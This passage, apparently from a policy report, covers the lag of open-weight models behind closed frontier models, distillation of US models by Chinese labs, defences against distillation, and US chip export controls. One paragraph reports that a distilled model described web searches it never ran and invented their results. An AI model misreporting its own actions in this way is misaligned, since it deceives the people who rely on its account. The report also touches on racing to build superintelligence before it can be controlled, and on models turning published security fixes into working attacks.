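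*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index designed to track progress over several years. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that an earlier version of Fable had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

Other estimates cover a single skill. In cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on narrow tasks and a seven-month-old one on longer, multi-step attacks.

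| Published | Open-weight model | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Average of the best | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Average of the best since January | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | 8 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 6 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity only | UK AISI | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
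| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 3 months |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Raschka | 6 months |

It is hard to tell from these figures whether the lag is growing, because the choice of tests seems to matter more than any trend over the past two years. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and grew afterwards. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which matches dates on a single index, found that it peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, just before R1, and had fallen to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. UK AISI also found a shorter lag in cybersecurity than the six to ten months it had measured for earlier models.

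### Why the same model can look two or eight months behind

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how large the disagreement can be. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model was about two months behind. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing the results, put it eight months behind.

Some tests had become too easy to show a difference between the models. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, and neither had much room to improve. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Outsiders cannot check a private test, and CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China. But CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one science test, which makes a faulty set-up less likely.

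Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data, or a developer can adjust its model until it does well on them. Either would make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the lag on everyday work is probably even longer than the lag on private tests, because large closed laboratories have more business customers and less need to impress people with test scores.

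In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that most of it came from tests with private questions or answers for the first time. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 to 46, though the model had not changed. Private questions can explain only part of the fall, because the company also added new kinds of task, including scientific research. Kimi still came first on one of the nine tests.

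If the leaders improved a great deal in 64 days, a 12-point gap can be consistent with the 64-day lag that Raschka found for the same model when its weights came out, though it sounds much worse. The two results also come from different indices.

Other biases make open models look worse than they are. Private testers often protect their questions by running open models through outside hosting companies, where faulty software can lower the scores. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky result. OpenAI had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and this may have inflated its scores.

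Even a perfect test leaves some uncertainty. Epoch AI put the average gap at eight points in May 2026, but its plausible range for a single model, Kimi K2.6, was 11 points wide. The figures also change as time passes, even when nobody releases a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in the 29 days after its release.

Three to eight months seems a fair estimate of the lag on a typical general test in late 2026. The lower end comes mostly from broad indices of released models, and the upper end from tests with private questions. Anyone planning around a single number should check which tasks it covers.

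### Borrowing in both directions

Chinese developers have borrowed from American ones at several stages. DeepSeek built some of the small R1 models on Meta's Llama and the rest on Alibaba's Qwen. American companies say that Chinese rivals also trained on answers from American models without permission, which may partly explain why the lag is so short.

American companies then began to borrow from Chinese developers. Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers, which the press called war rooms, to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer service relied heavily on Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that by July 2026 prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. The American company Hugging Face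 even used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Meta studied a method that could help it train all its later models. A company that, like Airbnb, puts Qwen into its customer service gets a finished tool but learns little about making the next one. It can keep using the version it has without Alibaba's goodwill, but it depends on Alibaba or another developer for better ones.

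Whoever adopts an open-weight model also takes on its weaknesses. In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, though it resisted some attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get round its safeguards, whichever country the model comes from.

Both sides also start from much of the same text. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has collected web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. OpenAI took most of GPT-3's training text from it, and in 2024 DeepSeek searched it for mathematical pages to build a dataset of 120 billion tokens. Hugging Face cleaned up many years of the archive and published the result as FineWeb, a free dataset of about 15 trillion tokens. New developers can now download the kind of dataset that EleutherAI had to assemble itself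 for its copy of GPT-3.

Freely available text matters more as models train on more of it. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter (one the model uses to process a given token) had roughly tripled every year since 2022 in open-weight language models. But raw text is the part of the data that rivals were always likely to have in common. Developers keep secret their filters, the proportions of their sources, and the problems they buy or write for reinforcement learning.

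### Is a short lead worth racing for?

Arbel and Tokson argue that the United States should stop treating AI as a race with China because there is nothing lasting to win. A new military technology gives its owner an advantage until others copy it. To make the advantage permanent, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do research, or threaten it with annihilation. They think the commercial advantage is temporary too, because customers can easily switch to a better or cheaper model.

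Arbel and Tokson add that going faster may not even lengthen the lead. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI launched o1, and DeepSeek followed. Each time, the leader's progress showed its rivals which approach to pursue. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technologies leak much less: countries have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades. Those leads depend on factories and manufacturing experience, while AI methods spread through papers, paid access and people who change jobs.

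The measured lags fit this argument fairly well. American laboratories made enormous progress in two years but remained only months ahead. But the Chinese laboratories were racing too, so it is unclear from the record what would have happened if the Americans had slowed down. The Chinese laboratories also never quite caught up, and if one capability is decisive, reaching it three months early might be enough.

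The usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems better. This could make a short lead more valuable. Suppose that a follower repeats the leader's progress exactly three months later. If the amount of research each side's AI can do doubles every year, the leader's AI can do about 1.2 times as much as the follower's. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to a month, the leader's AI can do eight times as much. The lag is still three months, so a chart of lags would not show that the leader's advantage had grown.

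Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth would continue like this, because returns usually diminish in technology. Performance has tended to rise with the logarithm of compute, so each further gain takes several times more compute. Shortages of chips, factories and electricity would also slow the leader down. They expect rivals to catch up soon after the rivals' own systems begin to improve themselves.

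In the example, they are right if the leader soon hits such a limit, because the follower reaches it three months later and the leader's advantage disappears. If the rapid growth goes on for a year, the leader stays eight times ahead for most of that year, and a follower that only repeats its steps never catches up while the growth lasts. The disagreement is therefore about how long a burst of self-improvement would last and how much the leader could do before it ended, and current test scores provide very little evidence on either question.

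The example also assumes that the follower's progress does not depend on what the leader releases. If the leader stopped publishing and selling access at the critical moment, the follower might need much longer than three months to catch up, so a short lead could be more valuable than Arbel and Tokson allow. However, they doubt that even very advanced AI could disable a rival's nuclear weapons, since many of China's are not connected to networks. A leader with eight times the research capacity would still face a country able to retaliate.

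Their strongest argument is that a country may lose along with everyone else if it rushes to build a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, before anyone knows how to control it. A careful leader could use a long enough lead to solve the control problem first, but three months would cover only half of the six months that the extra safety work takes in Bostrom's illustration. A lead that short may tempt a government to race without giving it enough time to make the system safe.

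A few months' warning still helps defenders. According to UK AISI's figures, hacking capabilities that appeared in closed models have taken four to seven months to appear in models that anyone can download. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. With four months' warning, a software company could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Hospitals would find it harder to use the time. A critic of open release told The Next Web that hospitals cannot change tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs do.

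## Training on a rival's outputs, 2024–2026

Even if a rival keeps its model's weights private, a developer can buy access to the model and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. American officials think distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up to within months of American ones. People close to Chinese developers say it is only one of several reasons. Both views depend on how much a model can learn from another's answers.

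### How distillation works

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) provides examples for another model (the student). In the original method, published in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. Suppose the teacher has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra 90 per cent and Sydney 8 per cent. The student learns both numbers, so it also finds out which mistakes are plausible. If the teacher gives each possible next word *w* the probability *p*(*w*) and the student gives it *q*(*w*), training makes this sum as small as possible:

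−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

A customer who buys access usually gets only the text, so the sum reduces to −log *q*(*w*) for the one word the teacher wrote. A model learns from any other text in the same way. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name for today's practice.

A developer goes through four steps:

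1. It chooses questions in the skill it wants to improve, preferably ones with answers it can check.
2. It puts them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the full working if it can get it.
3. It throws out wrong, repetitive or muddled answers.
4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers when given the same questions.

Developers can also use the teacher less directly. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes developers using a stronger model to clean their other training data and to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can grade a sum, but judging whether a large piece of software still works after translation into another programming language takes a very capable model.

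### The Shanghai experiments

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried to distill OpenAI's o1 models within ten weeks of their launch. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments.

The first was in mathematics. The researchers collected olympiad-level problems and kept only those with numerical answers. They had a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the existing solutions in more detail, then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B on the rewritten versions to prepare it to write long solutions. Next, they trained it on tens of thousands of solutions from o1. The resulting model solved 13 of 30 problems from a difficult American school competition, while o1-preview solved 12.

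A lead of one problem could easily be luck. Besides, the student had beaten a weaker relative of its teacher. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the teacher was o1-mini, which solved 21 problems. OpenAI showed customers only a summary of o1-mini's reasoning, so the researchers prompted the model to fill in the details.

In the second experiment, the researchers selected about 5,000 of the solutions in which the teacher model reconsidered its own work. They used GPT-4o mini to translate these into Chinese, which produced 10,750 question-and-answer pairs in the two languages. They then trained a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on the pairs and tested it on subjects other than mathematics.

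| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions, first set | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Open-ended questions, second set | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Questions with a misleading premise | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Short factual questions in English | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Short factual questions in Chinese | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| General factual questions in Chinese | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Safety, average of three tests | 94.3 | 93.0 |

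The student model seems to have learned to plan an answer and check it, which helped with subjects it had not practised. It did not learn new facts, since mathematical solutions contain few. Its longer reasoning also created more opportunities for false claims, and it sometimes described web searches it had not run and invented the results. The open-ended scores come from three experts grading 100 answers, so they are only a rough guide.

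### What a student learns and what it misses

Worked solutions are generally more useful than bare answers for training a model on a rival's outputs. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on outputs from three commercial models. The small model initially got 1 per cent of school word problems right. It got 3 per cent right after training on answers alone, and between 52 and 55 per cent after training on worked solutions. The starting score is so low that some of the gain may come from learning to format answers as expected. On harder mathematics, the model scored 11 per cent after training on answers alone and between 12 and 16 per cent after training on worked solutions.

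Small models trained on a stronger model's answers fall further short of it than larger ones do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. On a school mathematics competition, R1 scored 80 per cent, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 73, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29. Models trained this way may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse on others. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, often do badly on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

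Some skills hardly transfer through distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found gains on most of the tasks tested but little improvement on a few logic puzzles, where using a stronger teacher model did not reliably help.

A developer can train a model on a rival's outputs and then improve it with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than distillation did on the Qwen models it tested. Huang and colleagues warn that a student can never surpass its teacher, which is a fair description of pure imitation. A follower that wants to overtake its teacher therefore needs its own problems, graders and compute for reinforcement learning.

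### The accusations of 2026

Suspicion of DeepSeek began before R1 came out. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. Three American companies made more detailed accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek's employees had written programs to collect the outputs of American models and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning.

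Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, gave the fullest account. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, account records and, in some cases, reports from other firms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

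In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the American policy group SCSP, collects the figures from both disclosures.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, computer vision |
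| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, using tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks |

SCSP cautions that these are Anthropic's own allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic competes with all four companies and supports tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in how people read the allegations. But it also has records that no outsider could have.

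Anthropic's February disclosure is much stronger evidence of heavy use of Claude by MiniMax than by DeepSeek. CNAS cites an estimate that the reported exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek used in training R1, according to Epoch AI. But DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges. If these were of average length, DeepSeek collected one to four billion tokens from Claude, less than the R1 dataset.

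In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, but named no company. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that Kratsios thought the resulting models only appeared to match American ones and rested on "fragile foundations". He promised that the government would share intelligence with American companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold the perpetrators to account. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought these steps reasonable but too weak to stop the practice. The State Department also protested to Beijing, and the Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander".

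In July the argument turned to Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Kratsios said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without detection, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against laboratories that built their models on "theft" (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*).

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Its central claim, quoted by CyberScoop, was that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They also matched particular American models with particular Chinese ones, saying, for example, that Moonshot had used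 GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the Chinese state directed or coordinated the distillation, although they wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The dates also weaken part of the case against DeepSeek. According to SecureWorld, the advisory links DeepSeek's campaign to R1 and an earlier model, V3, and lists the campaign's targets as several GPT-4 models, GPT-5, Grok 4 and various versions of Claude and Gemini. Only the GPT-4 models were on sale before R1 came out in January 2025, so the others could have contributed to later updates but not to the release that alarmed American investors and officials.

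### What the Chinese documents show

Reuters looked for evidence in documents that Chinese organisations had published. In August it reported on more than 80 papers and patents, some of which described military researchers using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems for defence (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026)). On 17 November it published a wider review of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)).

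The second review includes the Shanghai experiment with 10,750 examples and an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. The researchers improved and scored the material before training small Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. A smaller model learned from these plans how to organise such teams.

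A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because a Chinese team could make one expensive query to have an American model solve a hard problem, then keep reusing the solution. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way of spreading AI through manufacturing, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

Anyone can check these papers, so they are stronger evidence than a company's private logs. They show that training on a rival's outputs is common and that researchers often described it openly. But the models in them are mostly small or experimental, so the papers reveal little about how Chinese companies trained their best ones.

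### How much of the narrowed gap it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

Epoch AI has made the most careful public attempt at a number. Its question was whether distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. It looked at three kinds of evidence:

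- On one mathematics test, Qwen models trained on R1's answers matched models that had needed over a hundred times more compute in their initial training. On a graduate-level science test the saving was only several-fold.
- Olmo 3, an American open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens.
- OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, but people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

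Epoch AI concluded, with little confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of skills severalfold, but probably not tenfold. At the rate training costs have been falling, a follower on a fixed budget would otherwise have to wait about a year for a fourfold saving.

Nobody outside the companies can directly test how much Chinese models gain from training on American models' outputs. As CNAS explains, an analyst would have to train a Chinese developer's model twice, with and without those outputs, which would take the developer's private data and hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding than in abstract puzzles, perhaps because coding skills are easier to extract or because Chinese companies put their limited compute into skills that customers pay for.

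CNAS nevertheless thinks distillation matters a great deal. Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they spent so much effort on something that did not benefit them. They also have fewer specialist suppliers of expert-written training data than American companies do. Some Chinese researchers agree. Wang Xiang of Fudan University has said that the country's AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

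These points show that distillation is useful, which the sceptics accept. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that a stronger model's outputs are an efficient way to begin training a student model to reason, but does not think Chinese laboratories would slow down much without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that losing access to these outputs would set laboratories back temporarily. Independent laboratories would suffer most, because large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of data from their own users. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning.

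The timing does not fit the official view very well. On SCSP's chart, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. It had grown to about 9 by November 2025, although the agencies say the campaigns continued throughout that year. The gap might have grown faster without the campaigns, and earlier distillation may have gone undetected. SCSP warns that the chart cannot separate distillation from Chinese companies' own progress.

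Distillation probably shortened the lag and saved several companies a lot of money. Public evidence does not show that it is the main reason the gap narrowed.

A cut-off would also come too late to have its full effect, because Chinese companies can learn from one another's open-weight models, including any that have already been trained on American models' outputs. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teacher models, which reduces the need for Claude or GPT.

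### The Chengdu talks and the law

American officials took their complaint to the Chinese government at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026. According to three people who spoke to Reuters, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. A US official said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development and was open to acting where the conduct did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments. This is one side's account, and neither the Commerce Department nor the Chinese regulator answered Reuters' questions.

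Beijing has argued that the United States applies a double standard. On 27 July its commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)). After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers use everywhere, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

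The two practices differ mainly in permission. DeepSeek's licence for R1 lets anyone train on its outputs. OpenAI's terms bar customers, with some exceptions, from using outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic requires permission to do so. Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's terms in mind when they wrote in a footnote that their distillation was strictly for research and that they would not disclose it in full. Just Security acknowledges another charge of hypocrisy, since American companies trained their models on text they scraped from the internet.

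Distillation itself is not illegal, and breaking a company's terms is normally a matter for a civil claim. American lawyers have suggested several stronger grounds, all with problems:

- Trade secret law would require a court to accept that answers a company sells to the public can be secrets.
- Laws against fraud and unauthorised computer access fit better where someone used false identities, but prosecutors would struggle to bring anyone from China to trial.
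- The government can put companies on an export blacklist, but CNAS notes that export rules do not currently treat answering questions over the internet as an export.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 22 April, would have the government assess such campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and impose sanctions on them. Fedasiuk would punish the fraud but not distillation itself, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data and a ban would be unenforceable. That rule seems more workable, but it would not apply to a rival that got the same answers from an honest customer.

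### Defences and their cost to ordinary users

A company can try to recognise a distiller by its behaviour, such as sending tens of thousands of variations of an individually harmless-looking data analysis request from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Resellers make this pattern harder to see by mixing a distiller's requests with those of ordinary customers, and they replace accounts as fast as the company closes them.

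Even a good detector will wrongly flag many customers if distillers are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 heavy users are distilling. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers.

The September advisory recommended that companies give suspected accounts worse answers, such as ones with shallower reasoning, without telling them. A distiller who was told could switch accounts. The agencies wanted companies to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but SecureWorld points out that it is hard to tell a distiller from a large business customer or someone running a benchmark. Now that the recommendation is public, any heavy user might wonder whether they are getting the model they paid for.

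Identity checks are more predictable, but they add work for legitimate users. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers had exploited these most often.

Hiding a model's reasoning gives a rival less to copy, but it also prevents customers from checking how the model reached its answer. The defence is only partial, since *The Distillation Game* found that models trained on summaries of the reasoning learned less than those trained on the full reasoning, but still learned something. Developers can also alter outputs to make them poor training material, but this protection may not last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that it fails once the model trained on those outputs goes on to learn from its own attempts.

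Companies could instead identify the teacher model after distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compared models' answers with those of their known teachers at successive stages of training. In all 68 comparisons after distillation, the student's answers had moved closer to its teacher's, and 42 of these comparisons came from later stages of training. This could help a court or a government prove a case, though it would not get the capabilities back. The method would also be harder to apply to a model that had learned from Claude indirectly, through an open-weight model.

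Better defence against distillation would require competitors to share information about the requests they receive. A distiller can spread its requests over several companies, so each sees only some of them. Cloud providers also sell access to the models, and Amazon promises customers that it won't share their prompts with the developers. CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes, short codes computed from prompts, so that they can spot matching requests without revealing the text. It also wants the government to confirm that this would not break competition or privacy law. Customers' privacy is worth protecting, since most of them are not distilling anything.

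### Why selling access gives something away

A developer can keep its weights, code and training data secret, but it has to reveal its model's answers to sell them, and a rival can train on those answers. Making the answers less informative also makes them less useful to honest customers.

Training material of this kind is also cheap. Epoch AI notes that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost about $40,000. A hundred billion tokens, roughly what MiniMax may have taken from Claude, would cost $1 million, while a frontier training run costs hundreds of millions. Even if a company raised its prices tenfold, which would drive away most of its customers, copying would still cost much less than a frontier training run.

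Paid access therefore passes on more capability than the formal models of the early 2020s allowed for. Under the access deal that Stafford and Trager suggested, a follower that can distil the leader's system keeps some of the benefit after the leader cuts off access, so the leader has less control over it than over a follower that only rents the system.

Secrecy still gives developers considerable protection. A rival cannot distil a model until it has access to it, and then it needs time to collect outputs and train on them. It also learns nothing directly about the chips, failed experiments or training methods behind the original model. To keep a capability to itself for longer, a developer has to restrict who can use the model and give up the income from everyone else.

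## Government controls on chips, data and models, 2022–2026

The US government has complained about distillation, and it has also tried to hold Chinese developers back by limiting the chips they can train on. Chips are easier to control than ideas or files because customs officers can count them and stop them at a border, and a frontier developer needs many thousands of them. The United States is unusually well placed to control this trade because the few companies that make the best chips all depend on some American technology. American law can therefore cover a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer.

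### The first chip rules and the ways round them

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced rules that stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, called them "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". The rules also restricted chip-design software and chip-making machines, so that Chinese factories could not easily make replacements.

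The chip limits applied only to chips that had both fast processing and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with fast processing but slower connections. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on about 2,000 H800s.

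BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023. It now rates chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, compared with the main limit of 4,800 in the 2023 rules. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor, to the controls. BIS said that every type then in production exceeded the new limit (Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025)).

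Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, rented time on Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The rules did not prohibit this because for nearly twenty years the American government had not counted cloud computing as an export (Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*).

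### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS extended chip licensing to the whole world through the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three groups. The United States' 18 closest allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most countries could import a limited amount, typically equivalent to about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027. A buyer's chips did not count towards the limit if it bought no more than the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year.

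The framework was also the first American export control on model weights, and it applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the control on the grounds that such models would help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model weaker than the best open one, because export licences cannot restrict access to capabilities that anyone can download.

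Weights produced abroad also needed a licence if a developer had trained them on chips under American export controls. But this requirement relied on voluntary compliance, because nobody inspects files at a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned cloud companies that customers might send weights abroad "due to their digital nature". It therefore set security standards for the places where allied companies could store weights.

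Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion framework. On 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The older controls stayed in force. Guidance from June 2026 confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent anywhere outside the United States (CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026).

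### Reopening sales, then closing the cloud route

In January 2026 BIS made it easier to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. It had previously refused nearly all such applications, but would now judge each one on its merits. The new policy covered chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the 2023 limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set several conditions:

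- The seller could send China at most half as many of a given chip as it had shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sale could not delay any American customer's order.
- An independent American laboratory had to test the chips before they left.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

The first condition would let a company that had shipped a million H200s to American customers apply to send 500,000 to China. This limit is loose because American companies have already bought the chip in bulk. The Institute for Security and Technology objects in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the sales help China build better frontier models by giving it high-end chips it could not otherwise get.

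BIS kept its presumption against licences for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, but those companies could still rent chips abroad from others. Suspicion centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents Chinese customers computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have ended up in China. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

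On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to restrict the renting of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to such companies, equivalent to about 760 H200s. The rule does not regulate cloud services directly. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have exceeded the limit almost threefold, so the rule should cover most serious training runs. BIS counts connected sites together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among them. A developer could perhaps rent smaller amounts from several unconnected companies, but training one large model that way would be slow and awkward.

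Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there. BIS considers smuggling through these countries more likely than usual.

The same rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Framework, including the control on weights (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The United States now has stricter rules on chips and no export category for model weights.

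The government's relations with Beijing also affect how strictly it applies these rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

### China's draft controls

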